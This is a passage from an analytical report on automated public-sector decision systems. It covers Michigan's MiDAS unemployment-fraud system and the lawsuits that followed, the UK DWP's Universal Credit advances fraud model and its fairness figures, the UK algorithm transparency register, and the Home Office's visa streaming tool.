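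The agency also had a financial reason to be slow. Penalties went into a fund it could use, and the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* cites legislative analysts who found that the fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. MiDAS's errors brought in revenue for the agency at claimants' expense, though there is no proof that officials kept the system running for the money.

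### Federal oversight and appeals

Federal law requires states to give people a fair hearing when they deny unemployment benefits, and federal regulations require civil servants to establish the facts. These rules existed before MiDAS, but the US Department of Labor appears to have learned of the automatic findings only around August 2015, nearly two years after the system launched.

On 4 September a federal official warned the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that an automated system was not allowed to decide that someone had committed fraud. She replied that her staff had searched the federal rules and found no such limit. The department's formal report in November identified six ways the agency had broken federal law. By then the agency had switched off the automatic findings.

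Claimants could ask the agency to reconsider, then go to an administrative law judge, an appeals commission and finally the courts. But only 4,955 of the fraud cases from those two years, about 7%, led to an appeal. The agency's methods made claimants unlikely to know about a decision, and so unlikely to appeal against it.

MiDAS reviewed claims so old that many of the people it accused had long since stopped claiming. It sent letters to the address on file, or emails asking people to check an online account they now had little reason to use. Thousands of letters came back, and the agency did not follow them up. Michelle Davison telephoned with a new address after a letter to her was returned, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit, discovered the size of her debt on a credit report. The agency sought $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties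 from her.

Some claimants were partly to blame for missing the notices. Cahoo admitted that she had periodically deleted the agency's emails, and Kristen Mendyk accepted that she was responsible for keeping her address up to date. Mendyk also admitted reporting her wages incorrectly, but said it was a mistake.

The letters gave a telephone number, but state auditors found that more than 90% of calls to it went unanswered. According to Batchelder, claimants at hearings could not see the information behind the accusation. She also wrote that the agency privately sent judges its reasons, and that it took judges off fraud cases if they objected.

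The Michigan Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016), published in February of that year, examined the $47 million system. It found that judges hearing appeals upheld only 8% of the agency's fraud findings, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The rate for other disputes was 21%. The backlog of appeals had passed 26,000 in April 2015.

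Those results should have alerted the agency to a serious problem. But each judge could correct only the case before them, and MiDAS kept producing new cases. The auditors could see the whole system, but they reported six months after the automatic findings had ended. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that in April 2016 they called for clearer explanations to people accused of fraud. The agency said that it generally agreed with the February audit and was already making most of the changes.

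### What changed after 2015

Moffett-Massey said she ordered the switch-off in August 2015 because staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. The agency denied that it was responding to the federal investigation. Claimants had also sued it in April, in *Zynda*. The agency kept MiDAS for its other work but left fraud decisions to trained staff.

Turning off the automatic findings did not help people who already had debts. They got relief mainly through the *Zynda* settlement, in which the state agreed to suspend collection and review the old findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) presented the settlement as confirming reforms the agency had already made. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, had also pressed for a full review after the 93% figure came out. The state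 eventually promised refunds of $20.8 million.

In January 2017, the state moved Moffett-Massey to "special projects" (Associated Press, 2017). Her superior, Wanda Stokes, wanted lower penalties but could not reduce them herself because state law set them. Legislators later lowered the penalties, barred fraud findings based only on a discrepancy that a computer had identified, and cut the period for reviewing old claims from six years to three.

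The software proved harder to replace. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) complained that it could not change its systems quickly, and pointed out that it had chosen a contractor, the consultancy Deloitte, in November 2022 to replace MiDAS.

### Bauserman and the state's liability

Refunds did not compensate anyone for a bankruptcy or for years of living with an accusation of fraud. Grant Bauserman and two other claimants sued the agency in Michigan's courts for damages, arguing that it had taken their property without due process.

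The first dispute was about whether the plaintiffs had met the filing deadline. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court held in 2019 that Bauserman and Teddy Broe had, but Karl Williams had not. It sent the case back to the Michigan Court of Appeals to consider whether the state constitution allowed such a claim.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that the state can owe damages when it violates someone's constitutional rights. Justice Megan Cavanagh's majority opinion held the state "liable for the harm it causes" in such cases, according to Associated Press' *State can be sued over fraud accusations* (2022). The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* lists two exceptions: when the constitution assigns enforcement of the right to another branch of government, and when another branch has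 already provided an adequate remedy.

The ruling allowed the claimants to seek damages, but they still had to prove their case. In October 2022 the state settled for $20 million with a class of roughly 3,000 people whose money it had seized. Most of the nearly 50,000 people the agency had accused were not in that class.

### Cahoo, the officials and the suppliers

In 2017, Cahoo and other claimants sued 19 agency employees and three companies in federal court. They wanted the people and firms behind MiDAS to pay damages themselves.

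Officials in such cases have qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), claimants alleged that the state cut off benefits and seized money without giving them a proper chance to object, contrary to *Goldberg v. Kelly* and similar rulings. The Sixth Circuit appeals court let this due process claim proceed against officials, and the use of a computer made no difference to its decision.

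Lawson then refused to let the case proceed as a class action, because whether each person had received proper notice depended on individual facts. He dismissed the claims of one claimant, Hyon Pak, who had received and answered the older, clearer questionnaires. He also dismissed the claims against three of the five remaining officials, leaving Moffett-Massey and Geskey as defendants.

In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit granted both officials immunity by two votes to one. The evidence showed that none of the four remaining claimants had lost payments they were receiving at the time. Their fraud findings concerned past benefits, and the state took their money months or years later, after the appeal period had ended. The majority found no earlier case that clearly made the questionnaires and notices unlawful in those circumstances, and it did not decide whether they were lawful. It said it would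 still rule against officials who had used the program to take away benefits without any process.

Batchelder thought a jury should hear the case. In her view, the injury occurred when MiDAS declared people guilty, and a right to appeal was of little use to people who did not know about the decision. The majority shared many of her criticisms of MiDAS and called the program "difficult to defend as a matter of policy", but said the claimants had not connected the two officials to the undelivered letters or the unanswered telephones.

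Up to that point, the suppliers had fared worse than the officials. By late 2020 only two of the three companies, FAST and CSG, remained. FAST argued that the agency alone had controlled the logic trees, and that FAST had followed instructions in good faith when no law forbade automatic findings. CSG said it had only given advice and had no power to set policy or run the software. Both firms denied that the claimants' cases had been truly automatic, saying that agency employees had opened or handled them.

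Lawson rejected these arguments as grounds for ending the case. FAST had configured almost all of MiDAS and agreed to develop the templates for its letters. He noted that Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims, and that "just following orders" was not a respected defence. He found it a closer question whether CSG had helped to cause the harm, but CSG had managed the project as well as giving advice. The private firms could not claim the officials' qualified immunity.

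His 2021 ruling allowed a jury to decide whether the companies were liable. A supplier can therefore face a constitutional claim for software that it built to a state's specification, but the claims against the companies in *Cahoo* were still pending when the appeals court ruled in 2023.

### Medicaid's new work checks

States are now automating another decision that depends on wage records. Medicaid is the public health insurance programme that states run for people on low incomes, under federal rules. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires many adults aged 19 to 64 to meet a work requirement to qualify for coverage. They must show that they spend 80 hours a month on work, volunteering or similar activity, study at least half-time, or earn at least $580 a month. The Act exempts some groups, including people with serious health conditions. About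 40 states, including Michigan, must comply by 1 January 2027, unless the federal government gives them more time.

The Act requires states to check reliable data, such as payroll records, before they ask people for documents. People whose work appears in those data do not have to prove it. But the wage records states already hold for unemployment insurance are quarterly, and the new test is monthly. A woman who earned $900 in January and nothing in February or March met the requirement in January, but averaging her quarterly wages to $300 a month would make it look as though she never met it. Averaging can also help people, and the Act uses a six-month average for seasonal workers.

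Equifax sells more detailed payroll data from employers' records through a service called The Work Number, but it is less useful for people who work for themselves or are paid in cash. A few large contractors supply much of the software. Deloitte, the firm Michigan chose to replace MiDAS, has worked on Medicaid eligibility systems in about half the states and built the one that Georgia uses for its own work requirement, which began in 2023.

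The Act's notice rules are much stricter than Michigan's were. States must tell each person about the requirement by post, or electronically if the person prefers, and in at least one other way, such as a text message. If a state cannot confirm that someone complies, it must send a notice explaining how to do so and allow 30 days for a reply, during which existing coverage continues. It must then check whether the person qualifies for Medicaid on other grounds and offer a hearing.

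The Act does not require an official to read the file before coverage ends. It left detailed standards to a federal rule due by June 2026, but under the statute itself, a person can be sure of a human decision only by requesting a hearing. Unlike in Michigan, people who miss the notice will not face a fraud penalty, but they can still lose their health insurance for not replying. Arkansas tried a work requirement in 2018, at first accepting reports only online, and about 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped it the following year.

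## The UK benefits department's fraud model for Universal Credit advances

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag requests for Universal Credit advances that may be fraudulent. An official then decides whether to pay, a step that Michigan usually skipped. The DWP's figures for 2024–25 show that the model referred some groups far more often than others, but officials were no more likely to reject the requests they reviewed from those groups. The DWP published these figures about four years after it began using the model.

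### How the model and the officials share the work

New claimants usually wait about five weeks for their first Universal Credit payment. Those who cannot manage until then can ask for an advance, which is a loan of up to the estimated first payment. The DWP recovers the loan from later payments. In 2024–25 the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, an average of about £570.

Every claimant once had to attend an appointment in person before getting an advance. The DWP now uses the model and other data checks to decide whose circumstances need a closer look. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the DWP's entry in the government's algorithm register, outlines the model, but the department withheld much of the technical detail to avoid helping fraudsters. Developers trained the model on past requests and their outcomes. It uses information from the Universal Credit claim to estimate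 the probability that a new request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an official, who reviews the evidence and approves or declines the advance. The DWP lists no outside company as involved in the model, so it cannot cite a supplier's trade secrets if asked how the model works.

The official does not see the score or know that the model made the referral. The DWP also sends officials some randomly chosen requests that the model rated low-risk, so an official who declined everything would be turning away people whom nobody had reason to suspect. This is a sensible guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence should raise doubts. How well it works depends partly on the share of low-risk requests, because if nearly all the requests in the queue are high-risk, officials may come to suspect any request they receive.

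Officials are not told when software has picked out a request for an advance, so they cannot tell the claimant. A claimant can appeal against a refusal in the usual way or ask for an advance again, and the refusal does not end her Universal Credit claim. There is no separate procedure for challenging the model. The DWP also does not have to give her the notice that data protection law requires for solely automated decisions, as long as the official's part in the decision is meaningful.

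The random requests also let the DWP measure the model's performance. In 2024–25 officials were 2.9 times as likely to find fraud in a request that the model had rated high-risk as in one from a random sample. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the DWP fairness assessment that contains this figure, states that the sample combines low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". Presumably this means that the DWP took the same percentage of each kind, which would make the sample resemble advance requests as a whole. High-risk requests cannot have made up half the sample, because its fraud rate would then have been at least half the high-risk rate, and the ratio could not have exceeded two.

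The assessment gives the ratio of 2.9 but not the two fraud rates behind it. Officials could have found fraud in 29% of high-risk requests and 10% of the sample, or in 2.9% and 1%. The ratio also compares the model with chance, so it doesn't show whether the model does better than a short list of fixed rules or an experienced fraud officer.

### How the figures came out

In March 2020 the National Audit Office, which audits government departments for Parliament, reported that the online service for advances had proved vulnerable to fraud. According to Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026), the auditors put the losses at between £98 million and £147 million, from about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months. In response, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tightened its controls and introduced the model in 2021. The auditors were concerned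 about lost money, and the people who later asked whom the new checks affected were mostly from outside the audit office.

One of them was Kate Osamor, an MP who raised the cases of 29 constituents in January 2022. Many were single mothers from Bulgaria whose benefits the DWP had suspended while its Risk Review Team examined their claims. Osamor complained that she could find little public information about the team. A later freedom of information reply indicated that the team compared records from different databases and did not use machine learning, so her cases are not evidence against the advances model. They do help explain why people worried about how the DWP's fraud checks treated foreign nationals.

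Freedom of information requests slowly revealed more. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) examined 51 requests about the DWP's automated fraud checks made through a public website since 2018. The department answered seven in full and 24 in part. In four cases it released documents only after the requester complained to the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law. Others who had requested the same documents but had not complained did not receive them. The Commissioner also warned the DWP that it risked being in contempt of court for withholding details of its methods.

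Those requests produced an earlier equality analysis of the advances model, which found bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality. They also revealed that the DWP was piloting four other models, which looked for undeclared partners, unreported savings, and errors or fraud in self-employed earnings and housing costs. The researchers warned that their information was still incomplete, partly because officials used terms such as "data matching" and "machine learning" interchangeably.

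The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, called on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to assess whether its models were biased and how they affected particular groups. The committee can summon senior officials and publish their answers, but it cannot order a department to stop using a model. The charity Public Law Project told the committee that the DWP had "rarely been proactive" in publishing information about its use of machine learning against fraud.

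Complaints also changed what happened to people after the software flagged them. The DWP used to put claims on hold while officials investigated. Neil Couling, a senior DWP official, told MPs that it no longer did this routinely after "feedback from claimants and elected representatives", according to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. The change may have helped claimants more than any of the disclosures, since being wrongly flagged does much less harm if payments continue. Jamie Thunder of Z2K, an anti-poverty charity, welcomed the change but told Big Issue that suspensions could last for months and were devastating whether a person or a machine caused them.

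The DWP published its first full fairness assessment on 17 July 2025, after a long campaign for its release.

### What the fairness figures show

For each group, the DWP calculated two ratios relative to a comparison group. The first compares how often the model rated requests high-risk, and the second compares how often officials then rejected those high-risk requests. The DWP treated a rejection as proof that the referral was correct. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the department calls a difference "notable" when the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

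The model was 2.80 times as likely to refer claimants aged 55 to 65 as those aged 35 to 44, but its referrals of the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. It was 2.27 times as likely to refer non-UK nationals as UK nationals, and its referrals of non-UK nationals were 0.97 times as likely to be correct.

The table shows how this could affect honest claimants, assuming that the model refers 1% of requests from each comparison group and that 30% of those referrals are correct. Both percentages are invented because the DWP published only the ratios. The table applies them to 10,000 requests from each group and treats a claimant as honest if officials approved the referred request.

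| Group | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio | Referred (invented rates) | Correct (invented rates) | Honest people flagged (invented rates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any comparison group | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 167 | 61 | 106 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 113 | 41 | 72 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 135 | 35 | 100 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 280 | 49 | 231 |
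| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 227 | 66 | 161 |
| Couples | 0.83 | 0.24 | 83 | 6 | 77 |
| Reported an illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 37 | 6 | 31 |

(The comparison groups are people aged 35 to 44, UK nationals, single claimants and people who reported no illness.)

Out of 10,000 claimants aged 55 to 65, the model refers 280 (10,000 × 1% × 2.80). Of these referrals, 17.4% (30% × 0.58), or 49, are correct. The other 231 people flagged are honest, 3.3 times as many as in the comparison group. For non-UK nationals, the model flags 161 honest people, 2.3 times as many as in the comparison group.

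The invented 1% doesn't affect these comparisons, because doubling it would double every row. The 30% has a small effect. If only 10% of the comparison group's referrals were correct, the model would flag 2.9 times as many honest people aged 55 to 65, instead of 3.3 times as many. That ratio stays at or above 2.80 whatever rate is chosen.

The real share of correct referrals may well be lower than 30%. The DWP estimated that fraud and error accounted for at most £60 million of the £0.8 billion it paid in advances, or 7.5%. If 7.5% of a random sample of requests were fraudulent, the rate among high-risk requests would be 2.9 times that, or about 22%. This estimate is rough because it treats a share of money as a share of requests and probably leaves out fraud that the DWP stopped before payment. But it suggests most of the people the model refers are honest.

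The largest ratio was for people aged 66 and over, whom the model was 49.24 times as likely to refer as people aged 35 to 44. Referrals of the older group were less than a quarter as likely to be correct as those of the younger group. People aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the data, because they can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances, such as through a partner. The DWP reasonably advised caution about such a small group. The disparity may have arisen because the model had too few past cases of that age to learn from.

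### How the DWP judged its own results

The DWP considered a result "good" if the two ratios moved in the same direction. On this view, it is acceptable for the model to refer a group more often if those referrals are also more often correct. The DWP therefore accepted the results for claimants under 35, couples and people who had reported an illness.

This is a weak test, as the figures for couples show. The model referred couples slightly less often than single people, and its referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct. Both ratios were below 1, so the DWP counted the result as good. But at the invented rates, the model flags 77 honest people in couples for every 70 honest single people. For each fraud it finds, it flags about 13 honest people among couples, compared with about two among single people. A better test would measure how many honest people in each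 group the model flags and how much fraud it misses.

The result for nationality is harder to interpret because honest non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as honest UK nationals to face an extra check, yet a referral was about as likely to be correct for either group (a ratio of 0.97). A defender of the model could take that ratio as a sign of equal treatment. If fraud really were more common among requests from non-UK nationals, a model whose referrals were equally accurate for both groups and that caught the same share of the fraud in each would inevitably flag a larger share of honest non-UK nationals. The DWP also points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so their requests may resemble those of an honest group.

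The DWP acknowledged that for claimants over 44 the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect", and it promised to retrain the model and repeat the analysis because of the gaps for age and nationality. But it concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and that it was reasonable to keep using the model in the meantime. The ratios alone do not support this conclusion, which depends heavily on the official's review and the short delay.

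### Judging the model by officials' decisions

Officials decide on the information available before payment, and they can refuse an honest person or approve a dishonest one. A rejected request therefore does not prove fraud, and the DWP's measure of accuracy combines the model's errors with the officials' errors.

Suppose the model refers 100 UK nationals and 100 non-UK nationals, and 25 people in each group are committing fraud. Officials catch all 50 but also wrongly reject 5 honest UK nationals and 15 honest non-UK nationals, perhaps because foreign documents are harder to check. The DWP would count 30 correct referrals among UK nationals and 40 among non-UK nationals. The model would look a third more accurate for non-UK nationals, even though it was equally accurate for both groups.

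A model retrained on such mistakes could also refer more people from the same group. Officials may then reject more of them, and the figures would seem to confirm that the model was right.

The reasoning is only partly circular, because officials do not see the scores and so do not simply agree with the model. The random sample also helps by showing how often officials reject requests that the model rated low-risk. But the same officials judge both kinds of request, so any prejudice or blind spot they share will affect both. Investigators could check for this by establishing the facts in a random selection of cases, whatever the first official decided. Sir Peter Schofield, then the DWP's permanent secretary (its most senior civil servant), told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025) that the department has no formal programme of this kind for advance requests and infers the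 amount of fraud from its wider statistics.

### The groups the DWP did not test

The DWP tested only one of the nine characteristics protected by the Equality Act, age, using dates of birth, and left out the others, including race, sex and disability. Nationality in this sense is not a protected characteristic in its own right. Being in a couple on a benefit claim is not the same as being married, and someone can report an illness without being legally disabled.

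Universal Credit claimants can choose whether to answer questions about their ethnicity and other characteristics. The DWP analyses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant group has responded, and the response rate among claimants the model rated high-risk was lower. The department set this rule because a ratio based only on those who responded could be badly wrong. For instance, people who are committing fraud may be less willing to fill in an optional form.

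But the rule means that the DWP cannot tell whether the model flags honest members of one ethnic group more often than those of another, or honest women more often than honest men. It also could not examine combinations, such as older women or disabled people from ethnic minorities. Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" and then used this as an excuse. The Court of Appeal did not accept a similar excuse from South Wales Police over its facial recognition software. A judge might accept the 70% threshold as a precaution against misleading statistics, but might also ask why the DWP did not write to a few thousand of the people it had referred to ask for the missing data, or publish the incomplete results with a warning.

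### Whether the model is worth having

The DWP argues that the model spares most claimants a check that everyone used to face. Demanding full evidence from all of them would slow down more than a million payments a year, while doing nothing would let fraudsters take public money. The requests the model flags for officials are 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as randomly selected ones. A person always makes the decision. When an official approves a high-risk request, the median delay is one day, while requests that no fraud check picked out are paid the same day.

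The median delay of one day is short, even for someone with no money for food, but up to half of these claimants could have waited longer. Honest claimants whom officials refused suffered the most, and the median leaves them out because it covers only approved requests.

Critics question how much the model achieves. In December 2025 the Public Accounts Committee questioned DWP officials about overpayments, after auditors qualified the department's accounts for the 37th year in a row because of fraud and error. The MPs asked how much fraud the model had prevented. Schofield replied in writing later that month that it had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from around 7,000 requests that officials rejected. That is about 2,300 requests a year, equivalent to less than 0.2% of the number of advances the DWP paid in 2024–25.

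If the invented 30% were the real rate, 7,000 rejections would mean the model had referred about 23,000 people, about 16,000 of them honest. At 22%, it would have referred about 32,000 people, about 25,000 of them honest. On either assumption, the DWP checked several honest people for each £1,000 or so it saved.

Trendall reports that when journalists asked whether the model's savings exceeded its cost, the DWP did not say. Caroline Selman, a researcher at the Public Law Project, said the small savings raised questions about whether the model was proportionate, because the DWP had justified it by citing the scale of the fraud and the model's effectiveness.

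Schofield argued that the department's improved controls had indirectly prevented much more fraud. This is plausible, since fraudsters may stop trying when they expect a check. But he was referring to all the controls together, so it is impossible to say how much the model contributed. In its fairness assessment, the DWP said that the model had "contributed to more than halving" the problem, but this is true only of some comparisons. The NAO's earlier figure works out at roughly £65 million to £100 million a year. The DWP estimated £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22, using a wider definition of fraud than the NAO had, and between zero and £60 million for 2024–25. The DWP's two ranges overlap so much that it is uncertain whether fraud fell between those years.

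The DWP needs some way of choosing whom to check, and checking a few people is kinder than checking everyone. This is a better argument for the model than the savings, which alone do not make a strong case. But it would apply equally to a simpler method, or to a version of the model that referred fewer honest older people and foreign nationals.

### The watchdog's clearance

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) protects the rights that EU citizens and some other Europeans kept in the UK after Brexit. It looked into concerns that the advances model discriminated by nationality and closed the matter on 6 August 2026 with no further action. The IMA concluded in a short public summary, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), that the DWP had effective safeguards and that these citizens were not at "any increased risk of experiencing disadvantage".

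The IMA had more access than campaigners or journalists. When its staff visited the DWP, officials showed them classified information, which satisfied them that "nationality, or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. Because the information is classified, the IMA could publish only a general account of what it had learned.

A model can treat foreign nationals differently even after nationality is removed from its inputs. Recent arrivals in the UK might have new bank accounts and few past addresses, and a model that uses such details could refer many more foreign nationals without recording their nationality. The DWP's own ratio of 2.27 shows that referrals were unequal, whatever the inputs. The IMA discussed the fairness assessment with the department but did not explain publicly how it reconciled that ratio with its conclusion.

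The ratio for Europeans alone might be lower than the DWP's figure, which covers all non-UK nationals. The IMA may also have decided that a day's delay is not a disadvantage. Outsiders cannot check either explanation. The IMA also relied on four documents, but the DWP itself wrote two of them, the fairness assessment and the model's entry in the algorithm register. The others were an NAO report on the department's accounts and a report by the data protection regulator. The clearance is therefore some evidence that the model does not use nationality directly, but weak evidence that it treats foreign nationals equally.

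### Retraining, and a new test on existing claims

The 2024–25 figures cover the model before the promised retraining, so they cannot show whether retraining narrowed the gaps. On 10 July 2026, the DWP sent MPs a further assessment, of the model's effectiveness, which the Public Accounts Committee published on 3 September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). A more effective model would not necessarily be fairer, since a retrained model could find more fraud and still refer people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often. To show that retraining had worked for this age group, the DWP would need to recalculate both ratios in the same way and find that referrals had become more even and more accurate.

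That autumn, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion officials had upheld, and how the results differed by protected characteristic. Lilian Greenwood replied for the DWP on 22 October that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (Spencer and Greenwood, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). She gave none of the figures he had asked for.

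The answer may be literally true. The advances model sends requests to an official who checks them before payment, and the DWP may not regard that check as a fraud investigation. But the department had already published some of what Spencer wanted to know, including the 7,000 rejected requests and the ratios for age, and Greenwood did not mention these figures. An MP who knew nothing about the advances model could easily have concluded that it did not exist.

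On 19 November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the DWP was testing an AI model to choose existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews. In these reviews, officials check whether someone is receiving the right amount of Universal Credit. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that they may find fraud, an honest mistake or an underpayment. The DWP said that staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

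Greenwood had listed the expansion of these reviews among the department's measures against fraud, without mentioning AI. Her answer and the November report are compatible if a review does not count as a fraud investigation, or if testing AI does not count as using it. Whatever the DWP calls the process, a claimant whom a model selects for review will have to prove her circumstances to an official.

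More is at stake for claimants in these reviews than in the checks on advances, because a wrong decision could reduce their regular income rather than deny them a loan averaging £570. The DWP also has a stronger financial reason to automate the selection. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP follow-up* (2026), the department overpaid £9.5 billion in benefits in 2024–25, mostly in Universal Credit, and underpaid £4.9 billion. A model trained mainly to find overpayments could leave underpaid claimants waiting for money they are owed.

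The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* (2026), published the day before Greenwood's answer, found that the DWP had many of the foundations it needed for innovation, such as testing changes on a small scale before expanding them, but should apply good practice more consistently. The Public Accounts Committee plans to question officials about fraud, error and innovation in its own inquiry. In June, the government announced Dame Sarah Healey as Schofield's successor. MPs could ask her for the new model's referral and accuracy ratios before the DWP decides whether to use it routinely.

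## The UK register of government algorithms and the Home Office's immigration tools

The UK government keeps a public register in which departments describe the software they use to make or shape decisions about people. Government policy has required departments to contribute since 2024, but nobody outside a department verifies what it publishes. The most disputed tools at the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, came to light through lawyers and campaigners rather than through the register. The department used these tools to sort visa applicants, engaged couples and migrants facing enforcement.

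### What a record contains and who must publish one

The register's template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), has two tiers. The first is a short description for the general public, with a name and a contact address. The second has more detail for readers such as journalists and campaigners. It names the official responsible and any supplier, and has fields for the tool's purpose, data and performance, how staff review its output, how people can appeal, and the risks the public body has identified. According to *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guidance for public bodies, most teams can write a record in three to five hours once they have the information.

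The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that deals with the public directly, such as a chatbot. Software that only scores or sorts cases is in scope even if an official makes the final decision. Departments must publish a record once they start a pilot. They do not have to register models that forecast demand or inform general policy, because these do not affect decisions about particular people.

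The requirement covers government departments and the arm's-length bodies that serve the public, such as HM Land Registry. Councils and police forces can choose whether to take part. Police forces had submitted only two records, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to an information request.

Officials decide what to leave out of a record by imagining that someone has requested all of it under the Freedom of Information Act. They can omit whatever the Act would allow them to refuse, for reasons such as national security, crime prevention or commercial confidentiality. If they would refuse even to confirm that a tool exists, they publish nothing about it. The policy describes such cases as rare, but they make it harder to interpret a missing entry, which could mean that a tool is secret, that a department forgot to record it, or that no such tool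 exists.

### How a voluntary template became compulsory

Officials launched the template in November 2021 and tested it with volunteer public bodies. They first prioritised chatbots and tools that influenced decisions that could affect the public (Data in Government, *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?*, 2021). On 6 February 2024 the government made the template compulsory for departments, starting with 17 that included the Home Office and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP).

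Parliament has never put the requirement into law, so a later government could drop it without a vote. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that a British public body can still use a tool it has failed to register, and faces no penalty for the failure. The Treasury's usual means of enforcement, control over spending, is also weak here. Departments seeking approval for their riskiest digital spending must explain how they comply, but *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) says that answering "no" will not lead to an automatic rejection.

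The government set departments a target of publishing, by the end of 2025, a record of every relevant tool they had identified by March of that year. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, reports that they met it. The Government Digital Service, which runs the register, overstated the result when it wrote that this provided "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. The target excluded arm's-length bodies and any tool that a department had overlooked or adopted after March, and each department drew up its own list.

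The register has nevertheless grown quickly. In May 2025, Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* reported that officials had added 53 of the 59 records in the previous 12 months. The latest count is in Das and Guha's *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), which uses data collected in June and July 2026.

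| Date | Records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Fewer than 10 | Pi and colleagues |
| January 2025 | 33 | Public Accounts Committee |
| 8 May 2025 | 59 | Data in Government |
| End of May 2025 | More than 70 | Government Digital Service |
| April 2026 | 125 | Trendall |
| June to July 2026 | 133 | Das and Guha |

The total is a poor measure of how much the register reveals about the decisions that matter most. On 20 November 2026, the register's search page, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, listed software that assesses the risk of reoffending alongside a mortgage repayment calculator and a chatbot that answers staff questions about using AI.

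### What the DWP withheld

The DWP published its record of the Universal Credit advances model on 16 December 2025, more than four years after it introduced the model and two weeks before the government's deadline. In 17 fields the DWP wrote only that it had withheld the information under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement. Those fields cover how often the department uses the model, how the model is built, which data the developers used, and how they collected, cleaned, stored and shared the data. The department withheld the model's name in one field but gave it in another.

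The government's main argument for secrecy is that people could exploit the details. If fraudsters learned that using a new bank account raised their score, they could use an older one. This risk is a good reason to hide a model's exact inputs and the score at which it flags a request. The official guidance also mentions cyberattacks and suppliers' intellectual property, though it says that "obscurity is a weak cyber security defence".

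The risk of fraud is a less convincing reason for some of the DWP's other omissions. A fraudster would seem to gain little from knowing how the department had cleaned its data. The DWP also withheld information on whether the data were complete and representative, which might have helped to explain the model's poor results for older claimants. Its fairness assessment had already revealed that the model refers people who report an illness much less often than others, which seems more useful to a fraudster. The exemptions policy suggests giving a broad description when the details are sensitive, but the DWP gave none in these 17 fields.

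Some of the completed fields are not much more informative. Under risks and mitigations, the department repeated the reassuring conclusion of its fairness assessment and described no risks. Under required training, it entered "N/A", although an official must judge every request the model refers.

Outsiders cannot appeal against these omissions. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that someone refused an answer under the Freedom of Information Act can complain to a regulator, but that the register has no equivalent process, so departments risk "marking their own homework". Anyone can make a freedom of information request for whatever a record omits and challenge a refusal, but this is slow, and the regulator may still side with the department, as it did over one of the Home Office's tools.

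### Visa streaming

In 2015 the Home Office introduced a "Streaming Tool" that rated visa applicants red, amber or green according to the supposed risk of their applications. The ratings depended partly on nationality. In 2017 the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration warned that the ratings might in practice start to determine decisions, and that officials might look for evidence that confirmed a rating and overlook evidence against it.

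The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI) and Foxglove, a digital rights campaign group, began a legal challenge in early 2020. They argued that the tool discriminated unlawfully by race, which under the Equality Act includes nationality, and that it contained a feedback loop. According to DIGIT, the JCWI said that applicants from "suspect nationalities" were more likely to be refused, and that biased enforcement and visa statistics then kept those countries on the suspect list.

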